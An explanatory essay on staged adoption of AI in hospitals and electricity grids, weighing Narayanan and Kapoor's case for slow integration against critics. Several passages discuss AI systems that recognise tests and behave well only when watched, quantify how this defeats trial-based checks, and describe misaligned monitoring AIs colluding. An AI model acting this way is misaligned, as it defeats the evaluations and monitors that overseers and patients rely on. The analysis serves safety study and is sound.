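# Safety lessons from slow AI adoption in hospitals and electricity grids

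## Sepsis alerts, grid forecasts and the stages of adoption

Hospitals and electricity system operators both use artificial intelligence (AI) to warn staff of trouble some hours ahead, while they can still prevent it. In a hospital, the trouble may be sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. In a grid control room, it may be a cold evening when demand exceeds what the available power plants can supply. Both kinds of institution often adopt such tools slowly. Staff test a model on old records, run it on live data without acting on its output, introduce it in a few wards or at one control desk, and then extend it or switch it off. "Slow integration" means this kind of staged adoption, with checks between stages, so that wide use comes years after the tool first exists. People disagree about whether those checks catch misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what its users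 want, or only ordinary inaccuracy.

### Sepsis and the alerts for it

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) attributes up to a fifth of all deaths worldwide to it. In the United States it affects more than 1.7 million people a year and kills over 350,000, according to *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*.

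Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and with measures to keep up blood pressure, and the treatment works better early. *Sepsis Bundle Compliance Before and After the Implementation of a Protocolized Sepsis Program* cites an estimate that the risk of death rises 9% with each further hour between arrival in the emergency department and the first antibiotic. This is a relative rise, so a 10% risk would become about 11% after an hour's wait. According to the review *Sepsis*, the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2026 international guidelines recommend antibiotics ideally within one hour for patients in shock or with probable sepsis, and within three hours for patients with possible sepsis if the concern persists. Several professional societies dislike rigid time limits because the diagnosis is often uncertain. Fever, a fast pulse and confusion also occur in milder illnesses, and no single test can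 confirm or rule out sepsis.

Hospitals use alerts in the electronic health record to recognize sepsis sooner. The software calculates a risk score from vital signs, laboratory results and other data that staff already record. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied one of these tools, the Epic Sepsis Model, across 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When a score crosses a threshold chosen by the hospital, the software alerts a nurse or doctor, who looks at the patient and decides whether to order cultures and antibiotics.

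A lower threshold catches more sepsis cases but also causes more false alarms. No single threshold suits every hospital. To catch 60% of cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at 14 in one health system and 37 in another.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Sepsis occurred in 4.1% of the visits that Wong and colleagues analysed at the University of Michigan's hospital. The table applies that rate, and the alert's measured accuracy there, to 1,000 patients.

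| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 25 | 163 | 188 |
| No alert | 16 | 796 | 812 |
| Total | 41 | 959 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a tool flags, here 25 of 41, or about 60%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 796 of 959, or 83%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, here 25 of 188, or 13%. A nurse at this hospital would answer seven or eight alerts to find one patient with sepsis.

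PPV depends heavily on how common the condition is. If only 2% of the patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield 12 correct alerts and 167 false ones. PPV would drop to about 7%, and staff would have far more reason to ignore the alerts.

Developers most often quote AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Michigan figure was 0.82. AUROC doesn't account for where the hospital sets its threshold or how rare the condition is, so a model with a respectable 0.82 can still produce 163 false alarms.

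The results also depend on what is counted. The table counts each visit once. When Wong and colleagues instead counted every 15-minute score and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours, they found that Michigan staff would have had to assess 69 alerts for each true one. Do and colleagues found a similar effect on AUROC. On one set of Berlin patients, the same model reached 0.67 when they assessed its predictions continuously and 0.61 when they took a single prediction six hours before onset. If a hospital compares two vendors' figures, the difference may therefore come from how each vendor counted.

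### What a grid control room does

Grids store little electricity, so power plants must generate it almost at the moment customers use it. If supply falls short, the frequency of the current drops and generators disconnect to avoid damage, which deepens the shortage and can cause a blackout. Balancing authorities are responsible for preventing this, and the United States has more than 60 of them, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *How it Works*. One of them, PJM, runs the high-voltage grid for more than 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., according to its *What Happens in the Control Room* (2026).

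The work starts a day ahead with a load forecast, a prediction of electricity demand. Forecasters base it on the weather, past consumption, people's habits and economic activity. They also forecast wind and solar output for the same period. Operators then choose which plants should be ready for each hour of the next day. They take the cheapest first, but allow for how fast a plant can change its output and how long it must run once started.

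Operators also hold reserve, which is generating capacity they keep available to cover forecast errors and breakdowns. Some of it comes from plants that are running below full output and can produce more within ten minutes. Slower reserve takes up to half an hour. On the day itself, operators adjust, or "dispatch", the plants to match actual demand. PJM sends a new instruction every five minutes.

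Operators must also know what would happen if a line, transformer or generator failed. They use contingency analysis, a simulation that removes one piece of equipment at a time from a model of the grid and calculates the resulting overloads. When an overloaded line trips, its power shifts to other lines, which may overload and trip in turn, causing a cascade. Anderson, Kincic and colleagues (2024), in *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies*, note that North American standards require a reliability assessment every 30 minutes, but that operators run one every five minutes, which leaves time to repair the software if a run fails.

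Overestimating electricity demand wastes money on idle plants, while underestimating it can use up the reserve. Kroposki, in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, compares the Texas winter peak of February 2021, 69 gigawatts, with an "extreme" forecast of 67. Plants also failed in the cold, and the Texas grid operator had to order utilities to cut off customers in rotation over three days.

Machine learning is furthest along in forecasting. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) write in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* that it now often outperforms older statistical methods, while the industry still approaches fully autonomous control with caution. Control-room assistants, which sort alarms or outage reports but leave the decision to a human operator, fall between the two. Anderson and colleagues describe US operators, many of whom come from line crews or naval reactors, as sceptical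 of new technology and insistent on extreme consistency.

### The stages, and the faults each can reveal

A developer first tests a model on past data, usually a random sample of records held back from training. This can reveal that the model has learned little or has only memorised its training examples, but it cannot reveal a fault that the training and test records share, such as the same error in how an outcome was recorded.

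External validation tests a model on data from places or periods that the developer did not use. The problem it typically reveals is dataset shift, a change in patients, weather or practice that makes live data differ from the training data. Do and colleagues took a sepsis model with an AUROC of 0.84 on American intensive-care records and applied it, unaltered, to 40,132 admissions at the Charité hospital in Berlin, where its AUROC was 0.67. Some of that drop may reflect a partly different definition of sepsis rather than dataset shift, because the Berlin records held no culture results and the team had to infer infection from three days of antibiotics.

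In a silent trial, the tool runs on live data, but staff do not see or act on its output. Grid operators often call this a parallel run. It can reveal faults in the path between the live data and the model that rerunning old records would not. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on past data but 0.50 in the silent trial, where it flagged every kidney.

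The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and had a different mix of left and right kidneys. Adjusting for age and side hardly helped. The main cause was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Once the researchers re-saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to about 0.85, and a retrained version reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. Because the clinicians never saw the predictions, the fault affected no child's care. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, which covers 75 studies from 2015 to 2025, found wide variation in how hospitals run these trials and no formal guidelines.

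Limited use, in which a few wards or one control desk see the output, shows how people react to it, which a silent trial cannot. At this stage, a hospital can discover that nurses ignore the alert, or that it takes time away from other patients. It may also find automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when their own judgement or other evidence should have led them to reject it. If the hospital randomly assigns patients or wards to the alert, it can learn whether patients do better with it, which can't be determined from accuracy figures.

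Wide use comes next, ideally through a staged rollout in which managers extend the tool to more users or sites in steps and decide at each step whether to continue. Use at more sites and over more years exposes rare conditions and local differences that a pilot is too small to include. Monitoring means continuing to measure the tool after the rollout. This is when slow changes show up, such as a hospital altering its laboratory tests or a region adding many rooftop solar panels.

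Rollback means switching off or replacing a tool already in use. It limits the damage from a fault that someone has found by other means, but it gets harder with time. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run the old and new versions of the sepsis model silently side by side, but the hospitals had come to depend on the alerts for patient care. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct study of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

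Many tools skip stages. Researchers found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of the 1,357 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised (HealthDay, *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices*, 2026). Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in electricity grids as of September 2025. Large utilities have their own test facilities, while small ones often buy a finished product and have little power to ask for changes.

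### Three grades of misalignment

A system is misaligned when it optimises or pursues something other than what its users want. The Toronto kidney model was inaccurate but not misaligned, because its developers had given it the target they intended and a file format problem caused the errors. Degrees of misalignment differ considerably in how alarming they are and how one would detect them.

Grade one is a wrong training target. Developers can train a model only on what somebody has recorded, so they often use a proxy label, such as a billing code or cost, in place of what matters. The model may predict the proxy very well and still serve patients badly. Wong and colleagues suspect that nonclinical labels contributed to the poor results of the Epic model's first version. A grid forecast can have the same fault. If engineers train it to minimise average error, a gigawatt too little counts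 the same as a gigawatt too much, though the operator may have to cut off customers only in a shortage. People choose the target, and they can find this kind of mistake by comparing the target with what users need.

Grade two is a tool that changes the outcomes it is scored on. Wong and colleagues used a common research definition, under which a patient counts as having sepsis only if organ function worsens and someone orders both a culture and antibiotics. An alert prompts doctors to place those orders, so it can help make its own prediction count as correct, and its measured accuracy can rise without benefiting anyone. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents organ damage, however, it counts as a false alarm. Similarly, a grid operator may respond to a forecast of shortage by asking the public to save power, and demand then falls below the forecast.

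Wong and colleagues checked for this problem and found that sepsis rates had not changed after the new model was introduced. The hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. This makes a large distortion less likely, although orders could still have shifted from patients without an alert to patients with one while the total stayed steady. The harm grows if engineers retrain or select models on such figures, because they then reward a model for prompting orders as well as for predicting sepsis. A silent trial cannot reveal this fault because nobody acts on the output, but it provides a clean baseline for comparison.

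A grade three system behaves differently in response to signs that it is being tested. The kidney model does not qualify, because the gap between its test results and live results was not a response to such signs. A conventional sepsis score cannot respond to them, because the same entries in the record produce the same number whether or not anyone is checking. A general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots, can do many tasks without having been built for any of them, and it works from text that may contain clues about whether it is being tested. If its behaviour depends on those clues, a silent trial that finds no problems is weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

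Slow integration may catch misalignment that fast deployment would miss, but this has to be judged separately for each grade: a wrong target, a tool that alters its own score, and a system that behaves well only when tested. In each case, the answer depends on which stage would expose the fault, how long that stage must run, and whether wide use from the start would have exposed it sooner and with how much harm.

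## The case that slow integration protects

The most widely discussed case for relying on slow integration is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, and they think people can keep control of it without a technical breakthrough. They argue against those who expect a superintelligence, an autonomous system far more capable than people, which its developers would have to make safe in advance.

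### Why use lags behind invention

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four processes. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns a method into a product. Adoption is one person's or organisation's decision to use the product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, often with changes to jobs, norms and laws. For a sepsis alert, a vendor may need a year or two to build software around a new statistical method, while hospitals may need far longer to rearrange nursing work around the alerts.

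A breakthrough can therefore speed up invention without speeding up anything downstream. Their historical example is factory electrification. Almost 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. They had to learn how to do this by experiment.

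Narayanan and Kapoor think the lag is longest where mistakes are dangerous. In earlier work, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these tools used decades-old statistical methods, usually regression on a few hand-picked inputs. None used transformers, the design behind current language models. They conclude that adoption in such work lags innovation by decades, and that safety is a major reason.

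The list is better evidence for the lag than for its cause, since an agency might also keep an old method because it is cheap. The two authors are fairly careful about this, calling their evidence "consistent with" strong safety-related speed limits and asking for more empirical work on the reasons for the lag.

Regulation imposes some of those limits. They cite the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act, and they expect new rules to follow where new dangers appear. Automated trading probably contributed to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices, and regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading. But regulation can let inadequately tested products through, as the scarcity of clinical evaluations for authorised AI devices suggests.

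The other limit is that nobody can foresee all the conditions in which a complex model will work. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the Epic sepsis tool, which looked accurate in the developer's validation but, in their account, missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. They blame an input that recorded whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Such an input lets a model "predict" sepsis that is already being treated, which doesn't help a doctor who has not yet noticed it. They write that such errors are hard to catch in complex models with unrestricted inputs, and that auditing methods will improve but are not yet good enough.

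General-purpose models have caused similar surprises. The developers of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot apparently did not expect conversations to last more than a few turns, and the chatbot behaved erratically in long ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think it was fortunate that little depended on that product.

### How each round of use teaches the next

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only a few hours to surpass human players. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars improved through a similar loop. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which yielded better data for improving the software. But this took more than two decades because a mistake on the road, unlike one in a simulated game, may kill someone, so developers could make each round of driving only somewhat larger than the one before.

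They expect other sectors, and sometimes individual organisations, to repeat this process. Much of what experienced staff know is unwritten, so a model cannot learn it from documents, and privacy rules may stop a hospital from sharing records with an AI company. So a hospital that has learned to use an alert well may be of limited help to the next hospital.

Narayanan and Kapoor also use self-driving cars as evidence that the market can reward caution. Of the four companies they compare, Waymo expanded most conservatively and had the best safety results. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit was notorious for lax safety, and Uber had to sell it. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and critics accuse it of using its customers as testers. Narayanan and Kapoor believe poor safety helped cause the commercial failures.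 Four companies are too few to establish a general rule, but the link is direct in Cruise's case because a company cannot run its cars without a licence.

The essay links slow adoption to safety by claiming that the risks of AI arise mainly when people deploy it rather than when they develop it. A model that misjudges patients harms nobody until a hospital uses it. If this is right, hospitals and regulators have many chances to intervene before an invention causes harm, however fast the inventions come. The essay leaves out military AI, which the authors think needs its own analysis.

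### Why a misaligned system should fail early

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to misalignment. They discuss a well-known thought experiment in which an AI takes an order to make paperclips so literally that it seizes the world's resources to make more of them. In their view, this ignores how organisations hand out responsibility. A system would have to perform reliably in less important work before it could control anything important, and one that took orders too literally would fail there. In their example, if a robot's owner told it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible and it ignored traffic laws or stole them, people would shut it down and redesign it.

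This argument is strongest when the fault shows up in ordinary tasks. A sepsis model with a badly chosen proxy label may pass every early test, leaving staff to notice that its alerts do not help patients.

Deception complicates this case, because a system might behave well during evaluation and early use, then cause harm once it had more power. Good behaviour on minor tasks would be weak evidence against that, so Narayanan and Kapoor turn to other defences. They call deception an engineering problem and acknowledge that researchers have already observed some of it in leading models. They argue that defenders have the advantage because developers can examine a model's internals, which the model cannot prevent, and use other AI systems to look for signs of deception.

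They also want limits outside the model that work whatever its aims are. Some come from traditional safety engineering, such as a fail-safe, which puts a system into a safe state when it malfunctions. Another, from computer security, is the rule that a program should have access only to what its task requires. They would make important actions reversible, and have people monitor the system and step in when it departs from expected behaviour. But they have little faith in having a person approve every action, because they argue that the person tends to end up approving actions without checking them, or else the organisation loses out to a faster, less careful competitor.

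### What grid operators say

The demands of their work lead grid operators to similar conclusions. PJM, a regional transmission organisation (RTO) that operates a grid, held a summit on AI at its Pennsylvania campus on 15 October 2026. Aftab Khan, its chief strategy officer, gives the company's account in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (2026). Le Xie, a member of PJM's board, asked how the industry should balance risk and value when reliability is "not negotiable". Khan rules out autonomous operation of the grid and writes that the operator's discretion is "more important than ever".

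Khan warns that PJM's caution must not become paralysis. PJM already uses HyperQ, an AI tool it introduced with Google's Tapestry project, to review applications to connect new power plants. The tool checks, for instance, whether the applicant has shown control of the site. A mistake there could delay a project or let a weak application through, but it would not immediately unbalance the grid. This is close to the path Narayanan and Kapoor describe, in which a tool succeeds at less critical work first.

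Khan also lists possible uses nearer to the control room, including load forecasting, planning for equipment outages and operator training. In each case, the tool would give people better information but leave the decisions to them. None would replace the physics-based simulations that operators run for contingency analysis.

Electric utilities, which own and maintain much of the equipment, also want evidence that a tool works. At a 2026 conference panel covered in T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption*, Erin Henley of Duquesne Light put repeatability ahead of accuracy, because consistent results give field crews confidence. An executive of an AI inspection company moderated the panel. The discussion was mainly about inspecting power lines and substations, so it provides little evidence about control rooms. Repeatability also protects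 against only some faults. Crews would soon distrust a tool that gave erratic answers, but a tool trained on the wrong target can be wrong in the same way every time.

Utilities may find it hard to stay patient. Mike Kerrigan of Southern Company told the same panel that the company expects to add about as much electricity demand in Georgia over the next several years as it built up in roughly a century.

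### Clarifications and revisions since 2025

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that "deployment is not diffusion", in reply to many readers who objected that people were already adopting AI very quickly. A company can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people in a day, but diffusion depends on how many use it, how often and for what. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but much of that use was for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor trust malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation to keep doctors from handing over their decisions to AI.

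In the same guide, they say they were wrong to dismiss the feeling that AI was arriving unusually fast as a cognitive bias, and they now think it has a real basis. People came to the internet gradually, as computers became cheaper and connections improved, so they had time to practise. New AI capabilities reach everyone at once, and people have to decide immediately whether to use them. High prices and scarce equipment therefore no longer slow adoption in hospitals as they once did, and managers have to impose the stages themselves.

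The guide also explains that Narayanan and Kapoor use slow diffusion chiefly to predict gradual economic change. Their main safety argument is instead that people can control AI systems even without solving alignment, and they say a reader could consistently accept either argument and reject the other. Someone who relies on slow integration to catch misalignment therefore needs both the delay and controls that work during it.

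Kapoor and Narayanan narrowed the claim further in May 2026, accepting in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that attackers can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. A hospital may take five years to approve an AI tool, and criminals can use a similar model to attack its computers in the meantime. They name hospitals and power grids among the poorly defended systems that will be at real risk. They propose building resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, partly by using AI to search such systems for weaknesses before attackers do.

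Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, has become more central to their thinking. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the AI Futures Project's rival forecast *AI 2027*, was surprised at how little they had said about it. They answered in the 2025 guide that it would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the technology. But they conceded in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved it. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan went further and suggested that regulating a fully closed loop of self-improvement directly would be better than regulating the amount of computing power a developer uses. On this account, people stay in control because they remain involved in the work, and that control can break down in such a loop.

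In their most recent statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also warn against slowness for its own sake. They announce a research organisation that will study the bottlenecks between AI's capabilities and its effects on society, and they describe institutions as a source of stability that nevertheless needs serious reform. They write that slowing change can give people time to shape a technology, but that protecting the status quo as a goal in itself blocks progress. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They would also ask whether researchers could run clinical trials faster. By this standard, a two-year delay helps a hospital only if someone uses the time to look for faults.

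### What should happen if they are right

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, hospitals and grid operators should find most serious faults early, while a tool still has few users or little authority, so the harm should be local. A fault that injures one patient in 1,000 would injure about one person in a trial of 1,000 patients, but about 100 in a release to 100,000. The trial limits the harm only if somebody notices the fault. Staff should also be able to stop using the tool, because they still have the older method and know how to work without the new one.

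The original essay names conditions in which this could fail. Social media companies spread their recommendation algorithms widely before researchers could agree on what harm the algorithms did, because it is much harder to trace a social ill to an algorithm than a crash to a car. Harm from missed sepsis alerts may be similarly hard to trace, since many patients die of sepsis even with good care and a missed alert leaves no obvious sign. Errors in a load forecast are easier to find, because operators can compare the forecast with actual demand the next day. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow that people might adopt a tool too quickly for regulators to keep up, or that one company's system might run on so many devices that its failure would be catastrophic. Faults in hospital or grid tools would be evidence against their argument if they came to light only after many sites had bought the same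 model, or after staff depended on it too heavily to switch it off.

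## Two cases against relying on slow integration

Two groups of critics reject the idea that slow integration will keep people safe, for nearly opposite reasons. Forecasters who expect very powerful AI soon think that careful hospitals and grid operators will have little influence on how the world adopts it, and that staged checks would miss the most dangerous faults. Some doctors, investors and energy officials worry instead that nobody benefits from a useful tool until it is approved.

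### The most aggressive adopters

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor. The group expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, but its argument about adoption doesn't depend on that forecast. The group argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most conservative users, when the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads.

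Its opening example is Grok, the chatbot on the social media site X. In 2025 Grok's developer released an update that, by the group's account, it had not tested. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. The developer withdrew Grok briefly, then restored it. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a system without common sense would fail in minor work before anyone trusted it with more. Grok did fail early and in public, but millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

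In hospitals, a doctor can consult a chatbot without the hospital's agreement or the preparation that earlier AI tools required. To install a sepsis model in the 2010s, a medical director held long meetings, paid a vendor, hired IT specialists and sent doctors for training, so even the boldest hospital was probably fairly careful. Scott Alexander, a doctor and member of the group, describes colleagues typing in a treatment plan and asking the model to check it for dangers or omissions. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

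Someone has to carry out each stage of slow integration, but nobody is responsible for doing so when a doctor uses their own chatbot. The hospital has not tested the model on its own records. It has no list of the patients whose treatment the model influenced, so it cannot compare their outcomes with those of other patients. It also cannot easily withdraw the tool, because it can turn off an alert in its own record system but can only forbid doctors to use a chatbot on their phones.

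The AI Futures Project therefore calls the debate over sepsis tools a relic of the 2010s, when few other uses of AI looked practical. Its claim that there were still no good AI sepsis tools is now more debatable. In May 2026, Bayesian Health announced the first US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearance for continuous AI sepsis monitoring, according to BioSpace. But a better sepsis alert would not change the group's main point, which is about where AI has the most influence. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) similarly argues that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about slow adoption, but that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not AI.

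The AI Futures Project considers AI laboratories, governments and armies the most important adopters. Laboratories face little regulation, know the models well and already use the newest ones in their own work. If those models help build better models, the lag between invention and use almost disappears inside the laboratory. The group cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The US Defense Department had also just signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

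Such figures measure use, which can be trivial. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that generative AI took up at most 3.5% of American working hours in 2024. The group replies that hours are a poor measure of influence, because an official could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in one session. Several news outlets suspected this had happened with US tariffs in 2025, though the government denied it.

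The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor leave a serious gap by excluding military AI, because armies depend on models from civilian companies. A government that wants those models for its army has a reason not to restrain the companies.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a fairly even-handed account of the dispute, describes how bold adopters could put pressure on everyone else. Start-ups, lightly regulated countries or companies that ignore rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, might outcompete cautious organisations. The failure of Uber's self-driving unit suggests that this doesn't always work. But a careless health company might avoid the consequences for longer, because harm from bad medical advice is harder to trace than harm from a crash.

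### Why a clean trial may prove little

Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety to slow each round of learning, as it did for self-driving cars. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours. On this view, self-driving software took two decades because it needed far more examples than a person does, and future systems may need fewer. But learning a skill quickly doesn't show that it is safe. If a system learned to drive in a week, engineers would still need to test it over many miles of road to find out whether it caused a rare kind of crash.

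Testing becomes much harder if the system can recognise the test. The AI Futures Project accepts that monitoring and other outside controls are valuable while AI is roughly as capable as people, because they give people more time. It doubts that these controls would work against a far more capable system, and compares the problem to espionage. A good password may stop an ordinary thief, but not a foreign intelligence service, so intelligence agencies secure their computers and also worry about whether their own employees are spies. Similarly, people using an AI system have to worry about whether it is working against those who check it.

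This undermines an assumption behind staged checks in hospitals, which is that a fault appears about as often in a trial as in later use. Suppose an AI assistant gives dangerous advice to one patient in 100, and reviewers recognise such advice when they see it. In a trial of 1,000 patients, the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 23,000, so a clean result would be strong evidence that the assistant lacks this fault. Now suppose the assistant can usually tell when it is in a trial, and so gives dangerous advice to only one trial patient in 10,000. The chance of a clean trial rises to about 90%. Reviewers would need roughly 7,000 patients for an even chance of seeing a case, and no number would be enough if the assistant never gave dangerous advice during trials.

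How easily a model could detect a trial depends on the design. Old test records may contain outdated dates or drugs that give the test away. In a silent trial, the model receives the same live records as in real use, so a model that assesses each patient once would have little evidence of the trial. An assistant that follows patients for several days might detect that nobody acts on its advice. Limited use on a few wards removes that clue, but it exposes patients to whatever the assistant does.

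Narayanan and Kapoor would use other AI systems to look for deception. The AI Futures Project objects that this fails if the monitoring systems are misaligned too. In one branch of its forecast, the United States and China rely on misaligned AIs to defend against each other, and the two AIs make a deal. The project accepts that defence might work if some systems were aligned. This gives hospitals a reason not to buy an assistant and its monitor from the same developer, since both might have the same fault.

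### What waiting costs patients

If an alert could prevent 1% of the roughly 350,000 US deaths from sepsis each year, every year without it would mean about 3,500 preventable deaths. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can say which patients an unused tool would have saved, whereas a patient harmed by a faulty alert can be identified and might sue.

Waiting also means continuing with existing practice, which has its own errors. Diagnostic errors occur in about 10% of patients, according to an opinion article in Psychiatric Times (2026). An essay in The Fulcrum attributes hundreds of thousands of deaths a year to misdiagnosis, poorly controlled chronic disease and preventable medical errors. It argues that if a country learned it would have cars within three years, its leaders would build roads and help people learn to drive rather than wait for cars without any risk. But slow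 integration does not require zero risk either, and driving lessons are themselves a stage of adoption. AI might also prevent only some of the deaths the essay cites.

Hospital managers have more immediate reasons for impatience. F.J. Campbell of Ardent Health, a hospital operator, acknowledges in Fortune (2026) that bias, over-reliance and threats to privacy are real risks, but writes that "the status quo is not sustainable" while rural hospitals close and waits grow. Campbell cites doctors who postponed retirement after AI took over their most draining tasks. Their experience is a good reason to want such tools quickly, but it is little help in judging whether a sepsis alert is safe.

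Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, goes much further in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), an essay in the medical journal JAMA written with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and the investor Vinod Khosla. The four argue that AI working alone is likely to provide better care than doctors in cognitive tasks, and they expect it to be ready for some medical work, perhaps a lot of it, by 2030. Their most controversial claim, quoted in Medical Economics, is that doctors who supervise such a system to correct its errors will probably make its performance worse.

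This could happen even with excellent doctors. A doctor who overrules an AI system may correct an error or introduce one. Supervision improves accuracy only if the corrections outnumber the new errors, and a better system leaves fewer errors to correct. If Emanuel and his co-authors are right, requiring a doctor to approve every decision would cause deaths long after hospitals had adopted the tool. Emanuel told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that refusing to accept AI's wider role delays decisions about how to use and pay for it.

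Many doctors disagree. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, says physicians have to be in the loop and asks whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. The Psychiatric Times article cites errors in existing practice to argue for teams of clinicians and chatbots, which it expects to be more accurate than either alone. *AI is Not Normal Technology* warns about such teams using the example of chess, where former champion Garry Kasparov was still arguing in 2017 that a person and a computer together could beat the best computer, about four years after human help had stopped being useful. Chess players learn the result of a game within hours, but a hospital might take much longer to discover that its doctors no longer improved the system's decisions.

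Suchi Saria, the founder of Bayesian Health, lost a nephew to sepsis in 2017, which gives her a personal reason to want better sepsis care soon. In remarks that epocrates quotes from Johns Hopkins University, she said that by the time a clinician suspects sepsis, "the clock has been running", often for hours or days. Yet in the company's announcement, she attributes the FDA clearance to more than a decade of research, validation and use in hospitals, and says clinical AI should have to meet that standard. Her company benefits if competitors must meet it too. Still, her example shows that someone keenly aware of the harm of late treatment can think years of testing were worthwhile.

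Some delays involve no testing. A hospital that postpones buying a tool until it has the money learns nothing about the tool in the meantime. Newly cleared sepsis software can qualify for extra Medicare payments meant to offset the cost of adopting it. In HealthExec's *'Our patients are waiting'*, David J. Stone of the University of Virginia and his colleagues urge hospitals to create clinical AI departments so that they can use live data and fit tools into doctors' work without repeated repairs. These departments would shorten the wait without removing any checks.

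A simple comparison shows when checks are worth the time they take. Let p be the chance that a tool has a serious fault, q the chance that the checks find it, and T the number of years they add. A sound tool would save b lives a year. A faulty one in wide use would cost h lives a year for D years, until someone noticed and switched it off. If nobody benefits from the tool during the wait, checking saves more lives than it costs when:

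p × q × h × D > (1 − p) × b × T

Suppose a tool has a 20% chance of a fault, and checks find 80% of faults. A sound tool would prevent 10 deaths a year, while a faulty one would cause 10 a year and be in wide use for three years before anyone noticed the fault. The checks would then prevent 4.8 deaths on average, but the delay would lead to 16 if they took two years, or 4 if they took six months. With these invented numbers, the checks are worth doing if they take six months but not if they take two years.

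### The Genesis Mission and faster use on the grid

The US government is making the case for speed in electricity. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to accelerate science with AI, federal data and supercomputers. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, a list of the programme's challenges, includes one for the grid, which aims to make decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improve electricity cost and reliability by at least 10%. The department wants to use AI in planning, connecting new plants, operations and security because demand from data centres, factories and electrification is rising steeply. It says utilities have "a low risk tolerance" and little ability to develop new technology, though PJM's managers regard much of that caution as part of their job.

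Engineers have already achieved this kind of speed in connection studies, which determine what a new power plant would do to the grid. In 2025, David Rosner, a member of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, wrote to six grid operators to encourage automation. He reported that one program took 10 days to reproduce a study that had taken nearly two years by hand, with largely similar results. Delay does harm here because a plant waiting for a connection cannot supply power on a cold evening.

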